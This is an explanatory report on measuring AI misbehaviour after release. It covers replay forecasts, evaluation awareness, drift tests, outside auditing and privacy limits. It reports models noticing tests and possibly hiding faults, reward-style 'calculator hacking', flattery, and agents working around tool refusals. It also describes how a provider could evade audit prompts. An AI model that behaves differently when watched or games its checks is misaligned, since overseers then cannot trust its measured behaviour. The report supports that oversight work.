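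A provider could try to correct for the software by measuring the environment error on the model now in service and adjusting the candidate's forecast by the same factor. For example, replaying GPT-5.2 on its own conversations gave a harassment rate of 37.6, but the live rate was 56.0. Multiplying GPT-5.4's forecast of 36.5 by 56.0 / 37.6 gives 54, which is much closer to the live rate of 63.4.

This correction improves the forecasts for four of the nine kinds of disallowed content in the same table, worsens four and leaves one unchanged. The typical error falls only from about 1.5 to 1.4. The correction assumes that the software affects both models equally and does not change. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI lists changes in traffic and changes over time in its internal processing as reasons its estimates are imperfect.

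### Old conversations and missing replies

The GPT-5.4 forecast used conversations from 11 December to 31 January, while the live measurements ran from 12 to 26 March. Every conversation was therefore at least 40 days older than the live traffic, and many came from the Christmas holidays, when fewer people have coursework. Williams and colleagues chose a long window because it covers more kinds of request and depends less on the season. Their later analysis suggested that using only the most recent conversations might have been better.

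Old conversations also contain the old model's answers. If GPT-5.2 misunderstood a question, the user's next message may be a correction, and GPT-5.4 then has to answer a correction that its own users might never have needed to write. This can matter a lot when one instance of a fault makes the next more likely. Suppose a new model flatters the user in 1% of answers that follow a plain answer, but in 50% of answers that follow a flattering one. In long live conversations, the rate will settle at about 2%. If the old model never flattered anyone, the rate in replay will be 1%.

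Replay also stops after one response, so it can't show what the user would have said next. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating further turns in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures.

The result is plausible because GPT-5.4's own conversations include its users' real reactions to its earlier answers. The prefix error, at most a factor of about 2.5, therefore includes the effect of those reactions and of every other difference between the two periods. For most of the 20 categories, users' reactions probably matter less than the software does.

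Encouraging emotional reliance could be an exception, since dependence tends to build up over many turns. GPT-5.4's live rate for this fault was three times the forecast. It isn't clear how much of that gap came from GPT-5.4's own earlier replies shaping the conversation. OpenAI tests long conversations on this subject with simulated users, but it says those users are deliberately adversarial, so the results don't estimate how often the fault occurs in ordinary use.

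### Simulating tools

OpenAI's tool simulator for coding agents can use the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool results and read-only network access. The original session lets it reproduce failures such as a lost connection, which matters because models often misbehave when tools fail unexpectedly. The session becomes less useful once the candidate model acts differently from the original model.

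Williams and colleagues asked a judge to pick out the real ending of each session. Using all four aids together raised the share of simulated endings it chose from 11.6% to 49.5%. Each aid helped on its own, and their benefits appeared to be additive. The team also refined the prompts over eight rounds, alternating between making the simulator more convincing and making the judge better at detecting simulated endings.

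This is an impressive improvement, but a judge's failure to tell two transcripts apart doesn't prove that the candidate would behave the same way in both settings. A better judge might detect differences that this one missed. The endings also differed in more than their tools, because GPT-5.4 wrote the real ones and GPT-5.5 wrote the simulated ones. If the judge tended to choose GPT-5.5's writing but sometimes detected false tool output, the two effects could cancel out and produce a score near 50%.

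An average over all sessions is also a poor measure of realism in the dangerous ones. In its September replay of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI found 34 in which GPT-6 Astra did something a reasonable user would strongly object to. If the simulator had produced obviously false output in all 34, the realism score would have changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Simulated output can also be plausible but wrong. For example, the simulator may accept a command that the real server would have refused. If the candidate model tends to work around refusals, that behavior won't appear in the replay because the model never encounters a refusal. The transcript will still look ordinary.

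Comparing fault rates in replay and live use is a better check. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's coding sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates matched the live ones "just about, within error bars". Those error bars are wide for rare behaviour. The sessions also came only from OpenAI staff, and only from cases where the team could recover the full state of the code. Web searches by ordinary ChatGPT users might be harder or easier to simulate.

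### Faults too rare to replay

Live traffic contains rare faults that a replay is too small to show. If a fault occurs once in 10 million responses, a service that produces 100 million responses a day will show it to users about ten times daily. Live data's advantage here is mainly its volume, and the provider still has to find the faulty responses.

Even a much larger replay would miss faults that arise only in new kinds of conversation, such as requests that depend on a tool the previous model lacked. Only tests written for the new tool could reveal those faults before release.

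### Whether the model notices a test

A model that recognises a test may hide a fault, or may take risks it would otherwise avoid if it believes that nothing in the test is real. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to read each transcript and classify it as a test or real use. They also searched the chain of thought for statements that the model was undergoing an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model.

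| Source of transcripts | Classed as a test when asked | States that it is being tested | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four capability tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0.84% to 29.1% |

The classifier recognised the conventional tests easily, relying largely on obvious cues such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on live traffic mostly involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

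GPT-5.2 was answering its own users' conversations, which makes the close match between live traffic and replay less surprising. Everything in each transcript except the last response was real. A proper forecast uses a different model and older conversations, and this experiment didn't test whether the candidate model would detect those differences. The contrast with conventional tests is still large enough to show that replay removes most of the obvious cues that a model is being tested.

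GPT-5.2 said it was being tested in about 21 of 300,000 replayed responses, compared with 54 of 299,000 live ones. A reply in the comments on the forum post by Williams and colleagues suggests that models tend to make such remarks when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, and that the replay without tool simulation may have had fewer of these surprises. If so, the lower rate in replay is another sign that the environment wasn't quite realistic.

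Independent studies support the finding that models can recognise tests, though less reliably than OpenAI's table suggests. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models judged 746 transcripts from evaluations and real use. Their AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. Within each closed-source family, the newest model scored highest. Models may have done worse here than in OpenAI's table because OpenAI's conventional tests are unusually easy to recognise, or because the public conversations in this study look more like tests than ordinary ChatGPT traffic does.

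Li and colleagues also tested replay by having six models regenerate up to nine messages at the end of conversations that other models had produced, and then judge whether the results looked like tests. The original model's identity still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in the scores, however many messages the new model had replaced, so regeneration doesn't remove all traces of the original model. This is probably a smaller problem for OpenAI, which replays one GPT model's conversations with another GPT model, than for someone replaying ChatGPT conversations with Claude. The study doesn't show that a model notices it is continuing another model's conversation.

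*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separated suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. The researchers took real coding tasks from UK AI Security Institute staff and ran them in a simulated environment. When models were shown a simulated session beside a real one, most did worse than chance at picking the test, and the best was right 62% of the time. In the same environment, tasks that offered a chance to sabotage safety research still looked more like tests to the models than real sessions did. Replay has an advantage here because its tasks are real. A strange request that makes the model suspicious in replay would probably do the same in live use.

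Counting only a model's explicit mentions of being tested will miss much of its awareness. On SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark, the classifier identified every transcript as a test, but GPT-5.2's reasoning never mentioned being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to six open-weight models. In all six, the probes distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

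This limits what developers can conclude from a model's remarks alone. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentions being tested in its safety evaluations and on deployment prompts. The rates were similar except in the jailbreak tests, where the model sometimes pointed out that the user was attempting a jailbreak. The similar rates are a good sign, but the model could still recognize a test without mentioning it.

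The results for newer OpenAI models are more worrying than those for GPT-5.2. In the September coding replay, Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of its responses and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models had produced the original sessions, so OpenAI puts more weight on its realism test, in which the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time. But Astra's remarks are more direct evidence of what Astra noticed than a test of what the judge noticed. The card also reports almost identical rates of metagaming in live use and replay, which supports the replay method.

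Awareness at this level could have a small or large effect on a measured rate. If Astra behaves perfectly whenever it mentions a test, the measured rate will be about 10% too low when its faults would otherwise be spread evenly, and 50% too low when half of them would have occurred in those conversations. OpenAI checked for this effect by leaving out every task in which either model mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer on all tasks, so spoken awareness doesn't explain Astra's advantage. The check can't exclude cases where Astra recognised a test without mentioning it.

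Conventional tests are even harder to interpret for Astra. OpenAI says Apollo Research found that the model voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of test samples at the second-highest reasoning setting Apollo reported, and in 50.6% at the highest. Partly for that reason, Apollo does not consider the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests substantial evidence either way.

### Which evidence answers which question

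| Question | Evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does a candidate show a known fault more often than the current model on the same requests? | Replay | Both models can answer identical conversations in the same software |
| Could a release bring a new kind of fault that ordinary requests trigger? | Replay | The provider can search the responses before any user sees them |
| Would a new system prompt change a rate? | Replay | The provider can test the edit while keeping everything else the same |
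| How many faulty responses did users receive last week? | Live | Replay leaves out the servers and settings that users actually had |
| Is a fault on some servers or in some versions of the product affecting users? | Live | Replay may use different servers and software |
| What did users do after a faulty answer? | Live | Nobody replies to a replayed answer |
| Are people making new kinds of request? | Live | Recorded conversations contain only past requests |
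| Was a forecast accurate? | Both | The provider has to compare the forecast with the live rate |
| Did an error come from the software or from old conversations? | Both | The provider needs a live rate and a replay on the model's own conversations |
| Did a rate rise because the system changed or because users did? | Both | Old prompts test the system, and live traffic shows what users now ask |
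| Does a model behave differently when it suspects a test? | Both | The provider has to compare the same model's behaviour in the two settings |

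## Monitoring by outside auditors and customers

Outside auditors can look for drift by sending a model the same prompts at different times and comparing the answers, as Chen, Zaharia and Zou did in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023).

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

Chen and colleagues compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the best-known test, they asked each model whether a number such as 17,077 was prime and told it to think step by step. In the first version of the study, published that July, they reported that GPT-4 had become much worse at this, and some news outlets ran headlines saying ChatGPT was getting stupider.

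Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model that always answers "prime" would score 100% on such a test, and one that always answers "composite" would score 0%, although neither can do the task. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the study did not show a loss of ability. They also criticised the coding test for failing any answer that had extra text around the program, without checking whether the program was correct.

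Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. This seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that all the versions were equally bad, but the two teams chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't get the answer from the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about 95% of composites have such a factor. The March version apparently identified easy composites correctly but answered "prime" for the hard ones, which would make both results correct.

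The June version had also stopped showing its reasoning, although the prompt still asked for it step by step. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. When Chen and colleagues asked for only a yes or no, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so the gap fell from 33 percentage points to 9. Most of the decline therefore came from the June version not following an instruction, and a different prompt might have restored the reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this does little to help a company whose product relied on the old behaviour.

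A drift test should contain easy and hard questions with different correct answers. It should ask each question in several ways, since a drop under one wording may disappear under another. It should also score an answer's content separately from its format, and the auditor should keep the raw answers so that others can rescore them. In an October talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) also raised the problem of contamination, where a model has seen the test questions in training.

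### Testing whether two sets of answers differ

OpenAI had labelled the March and June models as different versions, but customers more often want to know whether a model that is supposed to stay the same has changed. A black-box change test checks for this using only the model's outputs. The auditor sends a fixed set of prompts, stores the answers, sends the same prompts later and tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

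Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a widely used version. It measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

MMD = (average similarity of two old answers) + (average similarity of two new answers) − 2 × (average similarity of an old and a new answer).

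If nothing has changed, an old answer resembles a new one about as much as it resembles another old one, so the MMD is close to zero. Suppose two old answers match at 40% of positions on average, two new ones at 44%, and an old and a new one at 38%. The MMD is then 0.40 + 0.44 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.08.

To test whether an MMD of 0.08 is larger than chance would produce, the auditor pools the old and new answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the MMD. The auditor repeats this a thousand times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD of at least 0.08. If three do, p is 0.003, and the auditor can be fairly confident that the model's answers have changed.

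Gao and colleagues tried this on five open-weight models, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each of the two models being compared. Some of the altered models produced watermarked output, and others were quantised, meaning their weights were stored with fewer digits to save money. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test's median power to detect the alterations was 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights, where the answers hardly differ. It had more than a 50% chance of detecting 42 steps of further training, even when that training used only code and the prompts came from Wikipedia.

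They then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven services failed, meaning their answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's services failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Services from Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test, though the team says it told no provider about the research before publication.

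A provider can weaken the test by using a substitute model for only some of its answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried the test on a provider that mixed in such answers at random. For smaller models with a quantised substitute, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, the rate expected from false alarms alone.

### Cheaper tests

Repeating 250 requests every hour becomes expensive, but some services allow a much smaller test because they return the log probabilities that the model assigned to each token and to several alternatives. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply.

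The numbers vary slightly between identical requests, because the result depends on which chips handle a request and which other requests they process at the same time. The auditor therefore averages each token's log probability over several requests and calculates

S = (1/n) Σ |old average − new average|,

summed over the n tokens that appear in the replies. If three tokens had averages of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 and now have −0.52, −1.10 and −3.30, the differences are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30, and S is 0.14. Random shuffling again shows whether that is more than normal variation.

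Chauvin and colleagues compared this method with two others on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open-weight models. The AUROC is the probability that a comparison with an altered model gives a higher value than a comparison of the original with itself. The costs are for sending each prompt once an hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | What the auditor uses | AUROC | Cost per year |
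|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing, 25 prompts | Text | 0.670 | $146 |
| 100 algebra questions | Correct answers | 0.878 | $332 |
| Log probability tracking, one prompt | Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The intervals for the algebra questions and log probability tracking overlap considerably, so the clearest advantage of tracking is its lower cost. Tracking was also far more sensitive to some changes, such as removing about a thousandth of a model's weights. The inventors of log probability tracking designed this benchmark and deliberately included changes much smaller than those in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which helps explain why model equality testing did so much worse here.

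The team then sent hourly requests to 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and compared each day's replies with the previous day's. Their strict alert rule required S to exceed 1.0 and to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The rule fired 37 times, or less than once per service per year. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models and none affected OpenAI's 19 services. Nobody has confirmed the changes. Nebius said it makes changes regularly, but neither it nor Lambda would discuss particular ones. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

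Only 23% of the working services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned log probabilities. Providers can also make the requests more expensive. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. At the prices above, this would raise the cost of monitoring one of them from $0.14 a year to only about $1.70.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. They look for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. The temperature setting T controls how random the model's choice is, and the odds between two tokens with scores z₁ and z₂ are

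exp((z₁ − z₂) / T).

Suppose a tiny change in the model raises z₁ by 0.01 above z₂. At a temperature of 1, the probability of the first token rises from 50% to 50.25%, which takes a huge sample to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%. If the model hadn't changed, the tied prompt would still give each token half the time, and the chance of getting the same one ten times in a row would be 1 in 512. Most prompts are useless for this test because they have a clear first choice, so at a low temperature the model gives the same answer before and after a small change.

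To find tied prompts, the auditor sends random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the services tested. Chauvin and colleagues report that the method matches the best tests that use log probabilities and costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only tests. They ran it on 131 services from 34 providers.

Auditors of open-weight models can also run their own copy as a reference. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test that takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the local copy. It checks where the service's tokens rank in the local copy's probabilities. The test needs few requests to the service, but it can't be used on closed models such as GPT or Claude.

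### What a detected change means

These tests detect a difference without showing whether it matters. Chauvin and colleagues' log probability test doesn't reveal whether a difference comes from a new model or new chips. In one of their 37 cases, the tokens changed but the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the service splits text into tokens. Gao and colleagues' test compares answers position by position, so a model that started every answer with "Certainly" would look very different even if it gave the same information.

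Larger differences don't reliably mean worse answers either. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found that the MMD between two models accounted for only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy difference. Some pairs had a large MMD and almost equal accuracy because both models were usually wrong, but in different ways.

A change test can also miss serious faults. When Anthropic's routing fault began in August 2025, it affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. An auditor who sent 24 requests a day would have reached the wrong servers about once every five days, too rarely to change an average much. A fault like calculator hacking, at 35 per 100,000 responses, would appear on average less than once in ten audits of 250 answers. The test might still detect the update that introduced the fault, but the auditor wouldn't know that the update had introduced it.

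Testing the API also does not cover the products built on it. In 2025, the version of Grok on the social network X had three incidents involving altered system prompts, and xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees. The Claude Code faults of spring 2026 were outside the API too.

A change test is most useful to a business customer when the customer's own measurements change. If a company's support assistant begins to invent refund policies more often, for example, the company can send old prompts directly to the provider's model and compare the answers with those it stored. If they differ, the provider's model or servers may be responsible, and the company should grade both sets to see whether the new answers are worse. If they match, the company should first check its own software and users. Prompts from the company's own work are the best choice, because providers in Gao and colleagues'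 study failed its tests more often on programming problems and general instructions than on Wikipedia passages.

Providers could also treat known audit prompts differently from other requests. A request for one token in reply to "x", sent every hour from the same account, is easy to recognise. A provider could send it to an unchanged copy of the old model or return a stored reply. Chauvin and colleagues raise this possibility but report no case of it. They argue that a provider would risk creating inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

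An auditor can make such cheating harder by collecting baseline answers to 1,000 private prompts, then sending a different 50 each week, mixed with ordinary requests from several accounts. Each prompt would appear only once in the 20 weeks after the baseline. The auditor could also keep sending a few well-known prompts. If only the private prompts showed a change, the provider would need to explain why.

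### Replaying public conversations

To estimate how often a model misbehaves, an auditor needs realistic requests as well as a way to detect change. The public collection WildChat contains one million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for explicit consent to publish their chats with identifying details removed. An outside auditor can use these conversations in place of the private ones that OpenAI replays.

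When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the estimated misbehaviour rates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Such estimates can distinguish a common fault from a rare one, but they would be poor evidence that a rate had doubled.

WildChat was worse for comparing models. Using it to pick which of two models had the lower rate of a given fault gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so an auditor who relied on it would be wrong about which model was safer in that respect more than a third of the time.

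OpenAI's accompanying blog post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), reports larger errors than the paper. For the misalignment categories, the average error was a factor of 3.6 when the grader could read the chain of thought and 4.0 when it couldn't, compared with 2.5 and 3.1 in the paper. A footnote explains that the blog post adds o3 and the original GPT-5 to the paper's three models. If both sets of figures are simple averages over models, the errors for those two must have averaged about five. The paper's figures may therefore understate the error to expect on models outside the recent GPT-5 series.

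The blog post also reports errors about 37 times as large in six categories connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools or carries out long tasks, as in the other categories. This figure can't be on the same scale as the average of 3.6, because six of the eight misalignment categories are agentic and errors that large would have pushed the average above 25. It may come from unadjusted counts, where a fault with almost no cases in WildChat produces a very large ratio. The factor of 37 therefore deserves little weight, but WildChat still seems to be a poor guide to agentic faults, since a separate measure that allows for small counts also found significantly larger errors in these categories.

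This is to be expected, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages and 3% consist of a single greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to that in live traffic, although these conversations took place at least a year before the fault appeared.

Outside auditors would probably get less accurate results than OpenAI did. Sheahan and Carroll ran WildChat through the same safety systems as live traffic, but an outsider who calls the API may not get ChatGPT's system prompt, tools or filters, and also needs a grader that applies the same category definitions as OpenAI's. WildChat consists of people's conversations with OpenAI's models, and Williams and colleagues don't know whether it works as well for other companies' models. Developers may also have trained on WildChat, since anyone can download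 it.

To compare models across companies, Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four laboratories and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each answer contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but OpenAI made o3 too, so this check doesn't rule out a shared bias.

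A public set is still a convenient way to track one model over time. An auditor can replay the same sample every month to see whether the model's behaviour on those requests changes, and many of the errors in the absolute rates should cancel out when months are compared.

### Studies run by the provider for outsiders

A provider can also analyse its private conversations on an outsider's behalf. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic did this for the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford and METR. Each group designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

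The researchers wrote questions such as "does the assistant push back on the user at any point?", and Claude answered each question for every conversation. Anthropic's software, Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), then grouped similar answers and dropped groups that were too small. The researchers received a description and conversation count for each remaining group, but never saw the conversations themselves. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the company could review the results for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that would help people break its rules, but had no say over the conclusions.

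The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations. Of the three studies, METR's came closest to monitoring because it sampled Claude Code sessions from before and after a model release. It measured productivity, though, and its early results suggest that newer models save users more time. None of the groups set out to track a misbehaviour rate.

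The same approach could in principle measure such a rate, but the pilot showed that the wording of a question strongly affects the answers, and nobody can read the conversations to find mistakes. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, but some that worked there produced misleading groups on real Claude traffic. Anthropic removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had made the groups misleading.

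Anthropic also warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. A study with no "nothing notable" option would therefore greatly overstate how often things go wrong. These errors are like an ordinary grader's false flags, but an outsider has no labelled examples from the real traffic to estimate how common they are.

The sample left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, so it can't reveal faults that affect only them. Anthropic also withheld or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, mostly because they described ways around its safeguards. Those groups contained only 3% to 4% of the conversations, but they could make up a large part of the data for any study of misuse.

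The slow pace of this work is a bigger obstacle to monitoring. The partnerships began in February, and Anthropic published the first results in August. A drift monitor also needs repeated measurements, but each study used its own random sample and time window, and Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its privacy analysis if it supported studies that follow usage over time. Anthropic could make repeated measurement easier by approving a fixed set of questions once and running them every month, but it describes the pilot as slow and expensive and has not decided whether it can expand it.

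### Evaluators inside the company

The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit in the autumn of 2026 could avoid many of these limits. Anthropic is working with METR and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts open models and data sets.

METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Nobody could have done this by sending prompts to the API. The attack also differs from measuring a rate because it tests whether the monitor would notice misbehaviour.

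An embedded team could help with drift without running its own monitor. It could rerun the grader on a past week's sample and check whether the result matches the rate the company recorded. It could also read the alert history to see whether anyone changed a threshold after seeing the results, and whether investigations found a cause or were closed without one. These checks require access to stored samples and internal records, so outsiders should judge an embedding agreement partly by whether it grants that access.

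### Legal duties

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release by collecting and analysing performance data throughout their lifetime, following a written plan. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so an ordinary chatbot is not usually covered. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

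The EU's voluntary code of practice asks signatories that make the most capable general-purpose models to monitor them after release and to give independent evaluators adequate free access for that purpose. In the United States, audits under Illinois's SB 315 begin in 2028.

Neither Article 72 nor the EU code sets a numerical limit on drift, so the provider has to choose the threshold for an alert. A provider could presumably comply with either while its model's rate of fabricated facts doubled, as long as it monitored the system and dealt properly with any serious risk it found.

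## What privacy rules leave unmeasured

Providers have far better access to conversations than outside auditors do, but they can't measure all of their traffic. Some users refuse permission, and some conversations are deleted before anyone tries to grade them. Software strips personal details from others, and most employees aren't allowed to open the originals. These restrictions protect users, but they make measured rates less representative and faults harder to trace.

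### Consent and missing traffic

OpenAI's published misbehaviour rates for ChatGPT exclude the traffic in this table, including that of users who don't let the company use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues separately report some rates for employees' coding sessions but none for the rest of the excluded traffic, so the right-hand column is mostly informed guesswork.

| Excluded traffic | What the measured rate could miss |
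|---|---|
| Users who opted out | Faults on subjects that privacy-conscious people discuss |
| Temporary chats | Faults on health, money or relationships, if people use this mode for sensitive subjects |
| Enterprise accounts | Errors in work on company documents |
| API traffic | Faults that appear under other companies' system prompts |
| Codex, the coding product | Faults in long tasks with many tool calls |
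| OpenAI employees | Probably little, since staff are not typical customers |
| Conversations with attachments | Misread or invented details from users' files |

Williams and colleagues excluded attachments because of technical limits in their software rather than privacy, so OpenAI could presumably fill that gap without asking users for new permission.

In its 2026 research programme, Anthropic used Claude Code conversations only from people who had opted in to model improvement, but it mentions no such condition for Claude.ai conversations.

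Missing traffic biases a measured failure rate when the fault is more or less common there than in visible traffic, because the true rate is a weighted average of the two. Suppose the visible 70% of traffic fails at 20 per 100,000 and the hidden 30% fails at 60. The true rate is 14 + 18 = 32 per 100,000, but the provider would report 20. A larger sample of visible traffic wouldn't correct the bias. With 700,000 graded responses, the 95% interval would run from about 17 to 23, which excludes the true rate.

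The bias can also change over time. If the hidden rate doubles to 120, the true rate rises from 32 to 50 while the measured rate stays at 20.

Changes in consent can also look like drift. Suppose a provider can read two groups of requests, one making up 60% of all traffic with a misbehaviour rate of 15, and the other making up 10% with a rate of 50. If a news story about privacy leads the smaller group to opt out, the measured rate falls from 20 to 15, although the true rate across all traffic is still 32. A provider can usually count requests without reading them, so it should plot the visible share of traffic next to the misbehaviour rate. If both fall at once, a change in consent is a likely cause.

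### Retention limits

A retention limit requires a provider to delete conversations after a set time. It restricts how far back an investigator can look and which conversations the provider can replay. The newest conversations behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 forecasts were more than a month old when the team first registered those forecasts, so a 30-day limit would have required OpenAI to delete all of those conversations by then.

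Users can also delete conversations. They may be more likely to delete sensitive ones, so a sample drawn weeks later could contain too few sensitive conversations. Sampling soon after each conversation reduces the problem.

Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider generally doesn't store their requests and responses after answering. These customers can be missing from monitoring altogether. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for summarising conversations. The paper's usage analysis excludes zero-retention customers, and Anthropic also excludes trusted organisations with such agreements when it uses Clio for safety investigations.

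If the contract allows it, a provider could still grade each response as the model produces it and keep only the label. It could then calculate a rate from the labels, but it could not later regrade the responses or check the grader for mistakes.

### Removing personal details

Before evaluating conversations, OpenAI uses software to remove account identifiers and information that could identify someone. This can change the behaviour that OpenAI is trying to measure. For example, if the software replaces a date or a company's name with a placeholder, the model may guess what was there, and the grader may count the guess as a fabricated fact. OpenAI suspected that the software had contributed to the high rate of fabricated facts in its GPT-5.5 forecast.

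Removing account identifiers also makes it impossible to tell whether ten faults affected ten people or one. Anthropic had to link requests to users to report that around 30% of Claude Code users had encountered its 2025 routing fault. Giving each user a random code would keep their requests linked, but anyone with the data could then learn more about each person.

A conversation can identify someone even if it contains no names. If the only midwife on a small island asks about a lawsuit against her clinic, her neighbours could work out who she is. Rao and colleagues cite research on the risk that timestamps and details of an AI agent's activities could also identify its user. Tamkin and colleagues therefore define private information broadly enough to cover small groups, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees.

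Anthropic applies three criteria from the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on anonymisation to the data it publishes. Nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link the data to information about that person elsewhere, or infer something specific about them. A full conversation could easily fail all three even after software has removed the names, which is one reason to publish only summaries.

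### Limits on staff access

A provider's engineers may not be allowed to read even the conversations it has stored. During the serving faults of 2025, Anthropic's privacy controls kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

Anthropic doesn't say how much its privacy rules added to the delay, which also had other causes. More access to conversations would have helped with some of the faults more than others. A single English answer containing a Thai word would have been a strong clue to the corrupted output. The compiler fault would have been harder to diagnose from conversations, because a prompt that failed once could work on the next attempt. Engineers could have found the routing fault from server records without reading any conversations.

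In response, Anthropic promised to build tools for debugging users' reports without sacrificing their privacy. It also planned to fix similar faults faster by reusing some of the tools it had made during the investigation. It didn't explain how the new tools would work. One such tool could search restricted conversations and return only counts, such as the number of English answers with Thai characters from each type of chip.

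### How Clio summarises conversations

Clio (now Anthropic Insights) lets analysts study large numbers of conversations without opening them. It works in five steps:

1. Extract facets. A facet is one attribute of a conversation, such as its language or what the user asked for. A small Claude model reads each conversation and writes a short answer for each facet, with instructions to leave out private details. Ordinary software can calculate simpler facets, such as the number of turns.
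2. Cluster. An embedding model and a clustering algorithm group conversations with similar answers for one facet.
3. Drop small clusters. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Describe. A larger Claude model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again with instructions to omit private information.
5. Check for private details. A model reads the summaries and removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information.

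Clio then groups the clusters into broader categories for analysts to browse. In a demonstration on public conversations, one person asked for a caption for a video about marketing local businesses. Clio placed the request in a cluster about writing social media captions, so an analyst would see the general task and the size of the cluster but not the message.

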